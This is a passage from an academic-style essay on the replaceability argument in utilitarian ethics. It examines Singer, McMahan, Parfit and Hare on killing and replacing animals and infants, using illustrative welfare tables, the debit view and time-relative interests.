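McMahan agrees that Parfit's cases are a problem for the prior-existence view, but denies that they support replaceability, even for animals with the simplest minds. Each of the two women will have one child whatever she does, so she faces what Parfit called a Same Number Choice. A farmer deciding whether to replace a hen faces a Different Number Choice, because one hen will have lived if she spares it and two will have lived if she kills it and breeds another. The judgment that it is better to create a happier being *instead of* a less happy one does not imply that creating a happy being is better than creating nobody, still less that creating one can make up for a killing.

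McMahan's choice between saving a 20-year-old and creating someone who would live to 60 is a Different Number Choice, which he compares with a Same Number Choice that Parfit discussed. Parfit thought that the reason to create someone who would live to 80, rather than a different person who would live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who would then live to 80. Each adds twenty years of life, and some readers will agree with him. Few will think that the two reasons in McMahan's case are equally strong, and Parfit never said they were. He also did not infer from his judgments about Same Number Choices that there is any reason to create a happy person rather than nobody.

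The climate example does not avoid this problem. Energy policy would probably change how many people live as well as which people, but we condemn the wasteful policy because it makes later lives worse. We would condemn it just as strongly if the same number of people lived under either policy.

McMahan also argues that Singer cannot easily rely on Parfit's judgment, because it conflicts with Singer's own theory. Suppose we could either give an existing person a benefit she wants or cause one person to be born instead of another whose life would be worse by the same amount. Parfit thought that we have equally strong reasons to do either. But in *Practical Ethics* Singer gives priority to satisfying the preferences people already have, so he should think that the reason to benefit the existing person is stronger.

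So Parfit's cases refute Salt's rule that we must never take account of those who might have existed, but they do not establish that a new life has the same weight as the remainder of an old one. Singer could reply that McMahan's example involves a person, and that we would react differently if it involved a cow. If we could either save a two-year-old cow that would live to 20 or breed a calf that would live to 18, few people would feel sure that saving the cow matters more. But their uncertainty is no reason to think the two matter equally, and Singer needs other support for that claim.

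In 1979 Singer restricted replaceability to beings that are conscious but are not persons. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, he describes such a being as falling asleep with no expectations for the next day and waking with no awareness that it existed before. If someone killed a group of these animals in their sleep and replaced them with others, he says, it would make no difference "from the perspective of their awareness". He thinks that birth and death cancel out for such animals, though not for persons.

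This shows at most that the animals would not notice being replaced. On the deprivation account, death still harms them. Singer's description weakens the objection that killing thwarts an animal's plans or hopes, because such an animal has none. But it does not show that another animal can make up for the loss.

If the argument depends on the animal's mind, it does not depend on species, so Salt was right that it applies to human beings too. Singer imagines parents who, whenever a child is born, can order a clone of it as a source of organs. Technicians modify the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. The clones live happily in separate nurseries until surgeons painlessly kill them for their hearts. A modern Leslie Stephen could say that the clone has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs. Nobody would have ordered an unmodified clone,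 so the objection that the real wrong is stunting the clones' minds meets the same reply Stephen gives about the pig, that it would not otherwise have existed. According to McMahan, Singer had accepted by 1985 that replaceability extends to humans with minds like those of the animals, including newborn infants, and he was publicly abused for this rather than for his original claim about animals.

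### Hare's trout and the one-cow farm

R. M. Hare, who was Singer's mentor at Oxford, had fewer doubts. His moral theory is built on a version of the golden rule, which says that we should choose as though we had to live the lives of everyone affected by our choice. In an essay from the 1990s, he applied this rule to fish. Delon reports that Hare would have preferred the whole life of a trout on a small farm in the English countryside, including its slaughter, to the life of almost any wild fish, and to not existing. Hare also thought that Stephen's comparison made good sense, because happy people are glad that they exist and are presumably comparing this with not having existed. He held that existence is necessary for having any benefits, though it is not a benefit in itself. Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing is a further dispute.

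The trout example supports fish farming less than it seems to. Someone who imagines being a trout already living in the pond would rather stay there than die early. Delon argues more generally that an animal that could prefer its existence to never having lived would presumably also prefer it to being killed. Hare's own test requires that no alternative offer a better balance of good over harm, and breeding the trout and then sparing it seems to offer a better one. Hare can rule out this alternative only if the trout takes up room that another could use.

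Suppose, for example, that a farm can feed only one cow at a time, that each contented year of a cow's life is worth 10 units of pleasure, as it was for the hen, and that a breeder supplies a new calf only when the farmer orders one. If the farmer keeps a single cow for its natural life of twenty years, that life contains 20 × 10 = 200 units. If she kills each cow at two and replaces it at once, ten cows live on the farm over the same twenty years, and their lives contain 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 units. On the total view, the cows' welfare gives her no reason to prefer either plan.

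Now suppose that the farm has room for two cows:

| Room for | What the farmer does over twenty years | Units of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| One cow | Keeps one cow throughout | 200 |
| One cow | Keeps ten cows in turn, two years each | 200 |
| Two cows | Keeps ten cows in turn and leaves the second place empty | 200 |
| Two cows | Keeps one cow throughout and ten in turn beside it | 400 |
| Two cows | Keeps two cows throughout | 400 |
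| Two cows | Keeps twenty cows, two at a time, two years each | 400 |

While the second place is empty, this farmer is in the same position as the one with an empty coop, and killing the first cow at the age of two lowers the total by the 180 units of its remaining eighteen years. Once both places are full, killing and replacing a cow again gives the same total as letting it live. The total in these sums depends only on how many places are occupied and for how long, so the argument covers a full farm of any size.

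Money usually determines when a farm is full. If the farmer can afford feed only by selling a carcass every two years, she cannot keep one cow for twenty years, and her real alternative may be to keep none. That helps her case, since 200 units is better than zero. But if her customers could pay her the same amount to let the cow grow old, the killing isn't necessary for the pleasure, even if they are reluctant to pay.

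The tie also depends on treating all years as equally good. Singer and Mason point out that cattle on humane farms die very young, and miss years in which they would have matured, mated and cared for their calves. If the first two years are worth 8 units each and later ones 10, one long life contains 196 units and ten short ones contain only 160. But if every year is worth 10 units except the last five of the long life, which are worth 4 because the cow's joints fail, the long life contains 170 units and the short ones 200. The total view then requires the farmer to replace the cow before it declines, even if it would still have enjoyed those years. The pleasure people take in eating beef adds to the case for replacement, since ten young cows provide more of it than one old one. Delon notes that Hare's argument has this stronger implication, that killing and replacing animals is a duty where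 it leads to the most welfare.

### Which farms would qualify

Pollan and the chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, who both defend meat in this way, condemn factory farming and tell readers to avoid its products. Finding farms that meet the conditions is harder. Delon observes that commercial farmers generally have to send animals to slaughterhouses, that mobile slaughter units have limitations, and that labels for humane treatment are unreliable. Milk and egg production also involves killing, because the industry has no use for male calves, male chicks or females that no longer produce. Vegetarians who eat dairy products therefore need a defence of killing too.

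Efforts to raise welfare standards for large numbers of animals are limited by a shortage of land. Chan, Franks and Hayek (2022) examined a switch to slower-growing breeds of chicken in the United States. They concluded that without a drastic fall in consumption, many more birds would die each year, the extra land needed would be untenable, and the total welfare of the country's chickens might fall. According to Sentient Media, a nationwide switch to slow-growing birds on pasture would take up to 60 per cent more land and would be workable only if Americans ate 37 per cent less chicken, or about 63 pounds each a year instead of 100.

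Land use is a more basic difficulty for anyone who defends meat on the total view. Singer points out that if it is good to create happy beings, it is presumably good to create as many as the planet can hold, and mice take up much less room than cattle or people. Preferring happy people to happy mice does not solve the problem, because we can feed more people by growing plants than by raising animals, except on land suitable only for pasture.

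Farmland also displaces wild animals, a point central to Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan's 2005 paper against the larder argument, whose title includes the phrase "the illogic of the larder". As Carl Shulman explains on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013), Matheny argued that most farm animals' lives are not worth living, and that growing grain for livestock reduces the total number of animals, including wild ones. If we count only birds and mammals, eating chicken increases the number of animals and eating other meats reduces it. On numbers alone, the larder argument is therefore strongest for chickens, which most producers keep in the crowded conditions that the argument's defenders condemn.

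Shulman gives figures for plant growth that help explain the displacement. Temperate forest produces about 1,250 grams of carbon per square metre each year and tropical rainforest about 2,000. Cultivated land produces about 650, and people and livestock eat much of that. Clearing forest therefore leaves far less food for wild animals, although ploughing grassland makes little difference to plant growth.

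Matheny assumed that wild animals have lives worth living. If most of them have bad lives, as some animal advocates believe, displacing them is an improvement and the calculation supports eating meat. Shulman is agnostic about this. The result also depends on which animals have experiences, since most wild animals are small invertebrates. If insects feel nothing and we weight other animals by the size of their nervous systems, farm animals matter more than the wild ones they displace. The EA Forum's *Logic of the larder* reports that, partly because of this uncertainty, some advocates prefer reforms such as humane slaughter, which do not require people to change their diets.

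Even those reforms affect wild animals, because they change how much feed farmers have to grow. Grilo (2025), in *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful*, estimates that better conditions for meat chickens change the welfare of wild arthropods, such as insects and spiders, 46.2 times as much as they improve the welfare of the chickens. He cannot say whether the change is good or bad, and he allows that it might be negligible. A utilitarian who counts every sentient being cannot simply ignore these effects, although the estimate is more precise than anyone's knowledge of arthropod experience justifies.

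The best candidate is a farm of the kind Hare had in mind, with contented animals grazing where crops will not grow. It takes no grain from people, and if the land was always grassland, the farmer has cleared no forest. She would still have to kill the animals without frightening them and replace each one as it is killed. There are few such places, and Delon expects meat produced this way would be a luxury.

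## Singer's claim that persons cannot be replaced, 1979 to 2014

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer suggested that utilitarians might apply the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to persons. A new hen's life would then count in favour of killing the old hen, but a new person's life would never count in favour of killing anyone. As Persson records in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), Singer dropped this suggestion in the second edition (1993). By then he thought preference utilitarianism distinguished sharply enough between the two kinds of being. He was right to drop the combination, because it gave no reason to count a new hen's happiness but not a new human being's.

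### Persons and merely conscious beings

According to preference utilitarians, it is wrong to act against a being's preference unless contrary preferences outweigh it. A person can want to finish a degree, have children or simply go on living. Killing a person who wants to live is therefore wrong, other things being equal. A merely conscious being has feelings but is not a person, so it has no preferences about its future that an instant and painless killing could frustrate.

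To support this distinction, Singer imagines living the life of each kind of being, as Hare imagined living the life of a trout. He would have desires that extend beyond his next sleep, and that death could thwart, only if he were a person.

Preference utilitarianism alone would let the farmer kill her hen without replacing it. McMahan finds this highly implausible, and Singer avoids it by recognising a second kind of value. He says pleasure is good whether or not anyone has a preference for it, so killing a contented hen makes the world worse unless another hen's pleasure makes up for the loss. Killing a person also reduces pleasure, but it frustrates the person's desire to live as well, and Singer thinks someone else's birth is not enough to compensate for that.

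Singer has never claimed that all farm animals are merely conscious. *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (Zuolo, 2016) reports that he would give chickens the benefit of the doubt, though probably not fish. He went further in a discussion of his chapter that the National Humanities Center (2011) published. The philosopher Lori Gruen had pointed out that a cow on its way to greener grass has an interest in getting there, which we frustrate if we kill it. Singer replied that animals can anticipate the future to different degrees, and that painlessly killing one with short-term aims is wrong, but less so than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future. If so, beings don't divide neatly into the replaceable and the irreplaceable, and Singer needs to say how much a cow's replacement must add to make up for the first cow's frustrated interest.

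### Newborn infants and disposable puppies

In a passage from *Practical Ethics* reprinted in Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014), Singer argues that two utilitarian reasons for not killing persons do not apply to newborn babies. He says that babies have no preference for continued life, and that a policy protecting newborns less than adults would not frighten anyone, because anyone old enough to understand it is too old to be threatened by it.

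Singer's example is a newborn boy with haemophilia whose parents do not want to raise him and would have another child if he died. The boy can expect a life worth living, so killing him would be wrong on the prior-existence view, as Singer says in a passage quoted in *An Inclusive Litany* (1999). On the total view, the happier life of the next child outweighs the boy's loss, and it would be right to kill him if nobody else were worse off. Singer expects readers to find this bizarre. In an extract in *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012), he answers that we already treat some disabled members of our species this way. He means fetuses that women abort after a prenatal diagnosis, often intending to conceive again.

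In answers to common questions that Progress Pond reposted, Singer says that killing an infant is almost always terrible, because most parents love their babies and the killing does the parents a great wrong. He wants the law to let doctors actively end a baby's life when they and the parents have decided that the baby should die, since withholding treatment can mean a slow death from dehydration or infection. The wrong done to the parents is a side effect of the killing, like the family's grief for the dog Max. On Singer's view, the main reason not to kill a baby whose parents have abandoned it is the happiness it would have had, and another baby could have that happiness instead.

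Pauer-Studer recounts in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia* that these views made Singer notorious, especially in German-speaking countries. According to The Christian Century, he has received death threats, and organisers have cancelled conferences because of the controversy. When Princeton hired him in 1999, Commonweal warned that the appointment would give infanticide a broader audience. The controversy doesn't refute him, but anyone who is sure that it would be wrong to kill the boy with haemophilia has good reason to doubt either Singer's premise that only a preference for continued life makes a being irreplaceable or his premise that one child's happiness can make up for another's.

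In 1979 the philosopher Michael Lockwood raised a similar doubt about pets. Many families enjoy puppies more than middle-aged dogs and struggle to find someone to look after a dog during holidays. Lockwood imagined a company called Disposapup that would painlessly kill a family's dog when they left on holiday and supply a house-trained puppy when they came back. Each puppy would have a short, happy life that it would not otherwise have had. If dogs are merely conscious, Singer seems to have no direct objection to the business.

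Singer can reply that dogs are not merely conscious, and he emphatically told one critic that he does not deny that they have preferences about the future. This reply answers the case for dogs, but Lockwood could describe the same service for any pet that lives in the moment. People also find the case disturbing because the owners' reason is trivial. On the total view, though, even a trivial reason is enough to justify a killing if the replacement makes up for everything the killing takes away.

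### Wanting something to live for

The desire to live seems too crude a measure of how bad death is. In the 1992 paper *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan compares two people who want equally strongly to go on living. One wants to see her children grow up and to finish a book. The other is very old and ill, expects little good from the future, and wants to live because he is terrified of not existing. If death is bad in proportion to the desire to live, their deaths are equally bad, but the first person surely loses more. McMahan accepts that frustrating the old man's desire is bad for him, but not very bad.

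Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires explains the difference. The desire to scratch an itch is conditional, since we would be just as content if the itch disappeared. The first person's desire to see her children grow up is categorical, because it gives her something to live for. McMahan argues that removing a desire is as good as satisfying it only if the desire is conditional. For example, a parent who took a pill that stopped her caring about her children would not have got what she wanted. This is his reply to an Epicurean who might object that death does not frustrate categorical desires, because it removes them along with the person who had them.

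Some philosophers have concluded that death is no serious misfortune for a being without categorical desires, which are desires that give it a reason to go on living. On this account, a hen's desires for grain and a dust bath are not categorical. Ruth Cigman argued for this view in 1981, and she thought that having categorical desires requires some grasp of one's own life as something that can continue or end. Christopher Belshaw holds a similar view. According to Fuller (2022), in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, Belshaw thinks that losing future goods makes death bad only if the victim is also a person at the time.

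Human infants are a difficulty for this view. McMahan suggests that a baby who wants to be held may have a categorical desire, but that a sleeping baby presumably has none. It would be absurd if death were bad for babies only while they were awake. Adults also lose things they never wanted beforehand. Some people agree to have a child only to please their partner, then find that being a parent matters to them more than anything else. If such a person had died a year earlier, he would have missed something very good, although he had no desire for it. The hen likewise loses four years that would have been good for her, although she had no desire for them.

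Singer says that a conscious being has an interest in experiencing as much pleasure as possible. McMahan answers that it cannot have more pleasure unless it goes on living, so it also has an interest in continuing to live. David Sztybel, another critic in the 2011 discussion, added that we give dogs anaesthetics before surgery although they do not understand what these are for, and that we can likewise protect an animal's future. Singer answered that the dog wants to escape pain now. He doubted that beings with no preferences about the future have an interest in continued life, except in a sense in which a merely possible being also has an interest in coming into existence. The comparison is weak because the hen already exists and can enjoy the extra years, whereas nobody loses anything if the farmer breeds no second hen.

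So Cigman and Belshaw set too demanding a condition for being harmed by death. But the reply that death deprives its victim of pleasure does not show that anyone is irreplaceable, since someone else may have just as much pleasure. Singer still needs to explain why a new person's satisfied desires cannot make up for a dead person's frustrated ones.

### Hart's challenge and the debit view

H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, raised this problem in his review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics*. Preference utilitarians, like classical ones, want to maximise a total. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, Hart asked, why can't new preferences that we create take its place?

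Singer accepts that other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live. In 2011, the commentator R. G. Frey described a case in which millions of people intensely want one person to suffer and die, and asked whether their desires count. Singer replied that at the most fundamental level all desires count, even a sadist's. But he thinks that in practice we should keep laws and attitudes that give sadistic desires no weight, because victims of torture suffer far more than sadists would if they were denied the chance to torture.

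Singer answers Hart that creating a preference and then satisfying it is different from satisfying one that already exists. If someone is thirsty, we have a reason to give them water, but having plenty of water is not a reason to make people thirsty. Nor do we make ourselves thirsty for the pleasure of relieving the thirst. Singer infers that creating a preference puts a debit in a kind of moral ledger, and that satisfying it only cancels the debit.

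Mark Bernstein asked Singer why a preference utilitarian should object to killing Bernstein if a near-clone, who could exist only after his death, would satisfy more preferences than he would have. Singer answered with this debit view. The killer thwarts the victim's desire to live, which leaves a debit. The new person's desire to live creates a second debit, and satisfying that desire cancels only the second.

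The debit view also explains a common belief about having children. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will live in misery for a year or two, but do not think anyone is obliged to create a happy child. On the debit view, the miserable child's preferences leave debits that nobody can cancel, whereas the happy child's leave neither a debit nor a credit. The view also explains why Parfit's two women both did wrong, since each needlessly had a child whose life was likely to leave a larger debit than that of a child she could have had.

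But we sometimes create desires on purpose. Singer mentions people who walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite. He explains that they already want pleasure and that hunger is a means to it, so what matters is whether the experience as a whole is desirable. Persson remarks that this sounds like classical utilitarianism and is hard to reconcile with the ledger. In the ledger, the appetite and the meal cancel out, so the walk achieves nothing. If the walk is worthwhile because it makes the dinner more enjoyable, then creating a new person may also be worthwhile because she will enjoy her life.

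McMahan thinks the debit view is right about conditional desires. He discusses Parfit's example of a drug whose only effect is to make its users want another dose, which they can always get. Wanting and getting a dose every day does not make their lives any better. But McMahan denies that this is true of categorical desires. We start life with no desires. If acquiring a desire made us worse off and satisfying it only brought us back to where we began, satisfying our preferences could never make our lives good for us.

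Singer could say that new desires serve a broader desire we already have, such as the desire for a good life. McMahan asks what a good life could be on the debit view, besides one in which we satisfy the desires we already have. Wanting a good life would then give nobody a reason to take up the violin, since that would create new desires that might go unsatisfied.

### A dilemma about having children

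Singer himself noticed a serious objection to the debit view. Nobody satisfies every preference, so even the best life leaves a small debt, which seems to imply that it would have been better if none of us had ever existed. Lockwood had made a similar point in 1979. According to McMahan, Lockwood argued that if frustrated preferences count against an outcome and satisfied ones count for nothing, it is always wrong to have a child unless doing so prevents some weightier frustration.

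To test the conclusion, Singer imagines a Peopled Universe, in which several billion people enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and great art but die with some of their desires unsatisfied. He compares it with a universe in which nothing ever feels anything. If only preferences matter and the debit view is correct, the empty universe is better. Singer thinks the Peopled Universe is obviously better, because the lives in it have value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. He admits that a preference utilitarian could disagree and attribute our reluctance to choose the empty universe to an evolved instinct to reproduce.

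In 2025, McMahan raised a difficulty about the value, such as joy, that makes it permissible to have children. If unsatisfied preferences always outweigh this value, then having a child is wrong, because every child will have some unsatisfied preferences and no amount of joy can make up for them. If they do not always outweigh it, then enough joy in new lives can outweigh one person's desire to live, and persons are replaceable after all.

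Some simple arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Let *g* be the good that a new person's life would contain independently of her preferences, and *u* the amount of preference she would leave unsatisfied. Let one unit of unsatisfied preference weigh as much as *w* units of the other good. On the debit view the preferences she satisfies add nothing, so creating her is worth *g* − *wu*. Killing an existing person costs the *L* units of good that he still had ahead of him, and also frustrates a desire to live of strength *D*, so the total cost is *L* + *wD*. The new lives outweigh the killing when there are *n* of them and

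*n*(*g* − *wu*) > *L* + *wD*

Suppose that *g* is 60, *u* is 5, *L* is 40 and *D* is 50. The result then depends on how heavily we weigh preferences:

| Weight of preferences (*w*) | Value of creating one person | Cost of killing one person | New people needed to outweigh the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 140 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 540 | 55 |
| 12 | 0 | 640 | No number is enough |
| 15 | −15 | 790 | No number is enough |

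A greater weight makes it harder to replace people, but it also makes having children look worse. In the last row, creating this person is wrong. With a weight of 12, creating her is neutral, so no number of people like her could justify the killing. But if each new life contained 61 units of good instead of 60, creating it would be worth 1 unit, and 641 such lives would justify the killing. No finite weight protects persons against every possible replacement while leaving it permissible to have children.

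Singer had in effect already accepted the second half of the dilemma. In the 2011 discussion, Leslie Francis objected that greater credits can outweigh a debit in the ledger. Singer agreed, and said he had meant only that creating a new being with an equally good life does not make up for the thwarted preferences of the being killed. He added that his argument did not rule out justifying a killing on the ground that the replacement would have a *much* better life. So he held that replacing a person is harder to justify than replacing a hen. People who say that persons are irreplaceable usually mean that they may not be killed for the sake of a replacement at all.

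Singer might avoid the dilemma by giving absolute priority to preferences that exist, or will exist, whatever we choose. A possible child's frustrated desires would then not rule out having the child, and no number of new lives could outweigh an existing person's desire to live. McMahan suggests a similar priority as an improvement on Singer's theory, but his is not absolute, so enough new lives could still outweigh that desire. If the priority were absolute, any existing person's slightest wish would take precedence over preventing millions of miserable lives. Singer could limit the priority to the desire to live, but that would be very like a rule against killing, and it is hard to see what reason a utilitarian has to adopt one. McMahan accepts such a rule and rejects utilitarianism.

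Pluhar (1990) had already reached a similar verdict in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*. She examined several attempts by utilitarians to avoid replaceability, including one that tried to fit genuine moral rights into the theory. She concluded that none succeeds, and that people who cannot accept the killings that replaceability permits need a different ethical theory. McMahan allows an exception for utilitarians who hold the prior-existence view. They can reject replacement for every sentient being, but they must then say that the utter misery of a future life is no reason against creating the being who will live it.

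### Singer's conversion to hedonism

Three years after the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer gave up preference utilitarianism. *The point of view of the universe* (2014), by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, draws on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to defend hedonistic utilitarianism. The change seemed to put at risk Singer's claim that persons cannot be replaced.

In a passage that Zuolo quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that for a hedonist the difference between beings with and without self-awareness is "not intrinsically significant". They write that self-aware beings can perhaps feel greater pleasure, but presumably also greater misery. To explain why killing humans is generally worse than killing animals, they appeal to indirect reasons: the unhappiness of those close to the victim, and other people's fear of being killed too. Zuolo concludes that hedonism supports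 replaceability even more clearly than Singer's earlier theory did. McMahan finds the book's direct discussion of replaceability "brief and inconclusive".

The indirect reasons against killing do not apply to the hermit whose murder nobody discovers. If an equally happy person takes his place, a hedonist who accepts the total view has no remaining objection to the killing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that society should still teach people never to kill, because killers who trust their own calculations will often get them wrong. But they also defend esoteric morality, the view that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend in public. Zuolo argues that they fail to show that such secret exceptions to the rule against killing would be rare.

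McMahan decided that Singer's conversion made no difference to replaceability, because he thinks only the choice between the total view and the prior-existence view matters. If the debit view fails, a preference utilitarian who holds the total view must allow replacement, just as a hedonist who holds it must. McMahan suspects that Singer assumes, as most people do, that hedonists hold the total view.

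McMahan is right that the conversion does not decide whether persons are replaceable, but it does make replacing them much easier to justify. Once the desire to live has no weight of its own, killing the person in the table removes only the 40 units of good he had ahead of him, and a single new person with 60 more than makes up for the loss. The replacement need not even be a person. Singer (2011) had pointed out that hedonists must think well of a Happy Sheep Universe, where the only sentient beings are sheep that graze, breed and die swiftly and painlessly. Hedonists should prefer it to the Peopled Universe if it contains a greater surplus of pleasure over pain, which it could with enough sheep.

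## McMahan's time-relative interests, 2002 to 2025

Singer tried to show that persons are irreplaceable by appealing to what they want. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan asked instead how closely a victim's present mind is connected to the mind that would have enjoyed its future. The connection is usually strong in an adult human, much weaker in a cow, and almost absent in an embryo. McMahan thinks this explains why death is a much greater misfortune for some victims than for others. He later used this account to defend a limited version of replaceability.

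### Why the youngest victims are a problem

On the simple deprivation account, a death is worse the more good life it takes away, so the worst time to die is immediately after we begin to exist. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), supposes that we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. On this account, a fetus that dies at 28 weeks suffers a greater misfortune than a teenager who dies. McMahan finds this hard to believe, and finds it even harder to believe that, other things being equal, we have a stronger reason to save the fetus.

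The question also affects health policy. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage diseases do worldwide, measures deaths by the years of life lost and counts lives from birth. McMahan points out that this gives priority to saving a number of very premature infants over saving a greater number of ten-year-olds, which he calls "a terrible mistake".

*Age and Death* (Millum 2015) describes how Ben Bradley defended the simple account. McMahan had argued that if the account were true, it would be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds of coming into existence. Bradley answered that such a death is bad because of the years it takes away, and preventing the life gives nobody those years. If a doctor cures you of a deadly disease and something else kills you ten years later, you can't complain that the doctor deprived you of the years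 after your death.

Millum accepts Bradley's reply but thinks McMahan has a better argument from miscarriage. McMahan estimates that at least two of every three human conceptions end in a natural death before birth. Millum adds that the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with about 2.5 million other deaths. Yet research on preventing miscarriage receives only a small fraction of one institute's $1.3 billion, out of a national medical research budget of almost $31 billion. If people thought a fetus loses more by dying than anyone else does, they would demand much more funding for this research.

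Spending is weak evidence about how bad these deaths are, since people also neglect misfortunes they rarely see or think they cannot prevent. Bradley could also say that the fetus suffers an enormous harm that matters little because the fetus has low moral status. But as Millum says, people who are untroubled by early miscarriages don't seem to believe that. They seem to think the fetus loses little. McMahan's account is meant to explain how a fetus with eighty good years ahead of it could lose little by dying.

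### What connects a mind to its future

McMahan starts from a case of Derek Parfit's, which he retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023). A man whose body is dying has two identical brothers, each of whom has lost both hemispheres of his brain. A surgeon transplants one of the man's hemispheres into each brother. If only one transplant had taken place, the man would have survived, since people can live with half a brain. After both transplants there are two people, and he cannot be both of them. So he no longer exists, strictly speaking, yet he has lost very little that he had reason to care about.

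Parfit concluded that it is rational to care about our own futures in a special, self-interested way because of a set of relations that normally accompany identity, not because of identity itself. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these relations come in degrees.

McMahan recognises three relations between a person's earlier and later selves. The first is direct psychological connection, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. The second is psychological continuity, which is made up of overlapping chains of such connections. For example, a woman of sixty may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being thirty-five, and at thirty-five she remembered being ten. The third is continuity of consciousness, which holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, including during sleep.

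Continuity of consciousness can matter even without the other two. McMahan adapts an example from Bernard Williams. He imagines learning that a process will erase all his memories, beliefs, desires and character while his brain remains conscious, and that someone will then torture his body. It would be rational for him to fear the torture, but he thinks this bare continuity gives us much weaker reasons, if any, to care about distant pleasures.

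In a passage of *The Ethics of Killing* that Millum quotes, McMahan says the strength of the psychological relations over a period depends on how much of the being's mental life lasts through the period, how rich that mental life is, and how far its earlier and later states refer to one another. Someone who looks forward to a holiday, takes it and remembers having looked forward to it has many states that refer to one another. A hen may keep the same tastes for years, but its mental life is less rich and probably contains few such references.

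McMahan also requires the relations to run through the same brain, a requirement Parfit rejected. If someone painlessly destroyed McMahan's body and created a perfect replica at the same moment, Parfit would have considered this as good for McMahan as survival. McMahan thinks he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. If McMahan is right, a replacement cannot preserve what mattered to the victim, however similar the two are.

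### From connection to interest

McMahan uses "interest" to mean a stake, so a sleeping baby can have an interest in something it does not want. In his view, the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be when it comes and on how strongly the being is now connected to itself at that later time. He calls such an interest time-relative because its strength can change over time.

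He does not say exactly how the two factors combine, but the simplest way is to multiply them. If the first year of a being's future is worth *v*₁ and its connection to itself in that year is *c*₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, and so on for later years, then

interest in living on = *v*₁*c*₁ + *v*₂*c*₂ + *v*₃*c*₃ + …

Connections usually weaken with time, so distant years count for less than near ones. For simplicity, the table uses one average connection for each victim. The figures are illustrative and not McMahan's. A good year of human life has a quality of 1, and the cow has fifteen years ahead of it at a quality of 0.3.

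| Victim | Value of the future | Connection to it | Interest in living on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo that has never been conscious | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Newborn infant | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Cow | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Adult with 60 good years ahead | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

The embryo loses the most good life, but its death is no misfortune for it because it has no mind to connect it to that life. The newborn is conscious, but it knows nothing of its future, and almost none of its present mental life will survive into adulthood. The table gives the cow a stronger connection to its future than the newborn has, because a cow changes far less in fifteen years than a newborn does in eighty. The cow's interest is still weaker because the future it would lose contains less good.

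As children develop, death becomes a greater misfortune for them, until the shrinking amount of life ahead outweighs any further growth in their psychological connection to their future selves. Millum thinks five-year-olds already have most of the relevant capacities, since they form close friendships, keep lasting memories and can fear death. McMahan does not claim to know the exact age at which death is worst.

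McMahan makes a second adjustment to the deprivation account. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) illustrates it with an accident that kills a man of sixty and a man of twenty, each of whom would have lived another twenty years. On McMahan's view, the older man suffers a lesser misfortune because he has already gained more from life. This would make the deaths of most farm animals somewhat worse than the formula implies, because farmers kill them young. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McKerlie (2005) doubts that past gains are a separate factor. If the younger man had no good years left to lose, we might still pity him for his short life, but it would be odd to blame the accident.

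### Limited replaceability and the problem of numbers

Like Singer, McMahan believes that we have an impersonal reason to create beings with good lives, one that does not depend on whose life the good occurs in. But he thinks we have a stronger reason to give a benefit to a being with an interest in it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that welfare in created lives counts at 0.2 of its full value. If a farmer kills the cow and breeds another that will also have fifteen years at a quality of 0.3, the new cow's life counts for 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which equals the first cow's interest in living on.

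A new person with 60 good years counts for 60 × 0.2 = 12, so at least five such people are needed to outweigh the existing adult's 54.

If each new life is as good as the future it replaces, the value of the lives cancels out, so how good cows' lives are makes no difference to whether one cow can replace another. The number of new lives needed is then the victim's connection to its future divided by the weight of created welfare. For the cow this is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. If the cow's connection were 0.4, the farmer would need two new cows. For the adult it is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so five new lives are needed.

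On McMahan's view, the cow's replacement must also live out its fifteen years. The total view doesn't require this, because a farm with room for one cow contains just as much welfare if the farmer keeps replacing the cow as if she lets it grow old. Suppose that she kills the first cow and then keeps five more in turn, for three years each, over the fifteen years it would have lived. On McMahan's view, the 4.5 units of welfare in their lives count for 0.9, which makes up for the first killing. But she also kills the later cows young, frustrating each one's interest in living on, and no welfare is left to make up for those killings. McMahan's account is therefore a stronger objection to ordinary farming than to a single replacement.

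McMahan illustrates replaceability with a human case. Like Singer, he appeals to the common view that a woman may have good reason to end a pregnancy after a grave prenatal diagnosis and conceive again. He argues that anyone who accepts this late in the third trimester should, to be consistent, also accept it for a premature infant who is younger and less developed than the fetus. He thinks the infant's interest in continuing to live is a stronger reason against killing it than Singer recognised, but that the better life of another child can override this reason when only one of them can live.

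The illustrative figures suggest a broader conclusion. The healthy newborn in the table has an interest of 4, while a new child with eighty good years would count for 80 × 0.2 = 16. Apart from the effects on parents and others, one healthy infant could then replace another. To prevent this, the weight for created lives would have to fall below 0.05, and then no single cow with equal prospects could replace the cow either. McKerlie reports that McMahan was prepared to accept that killing an infant is not seriously wrong as far as the infant's own interests and claims are concerned, although this conflicts with most people's intuitions.

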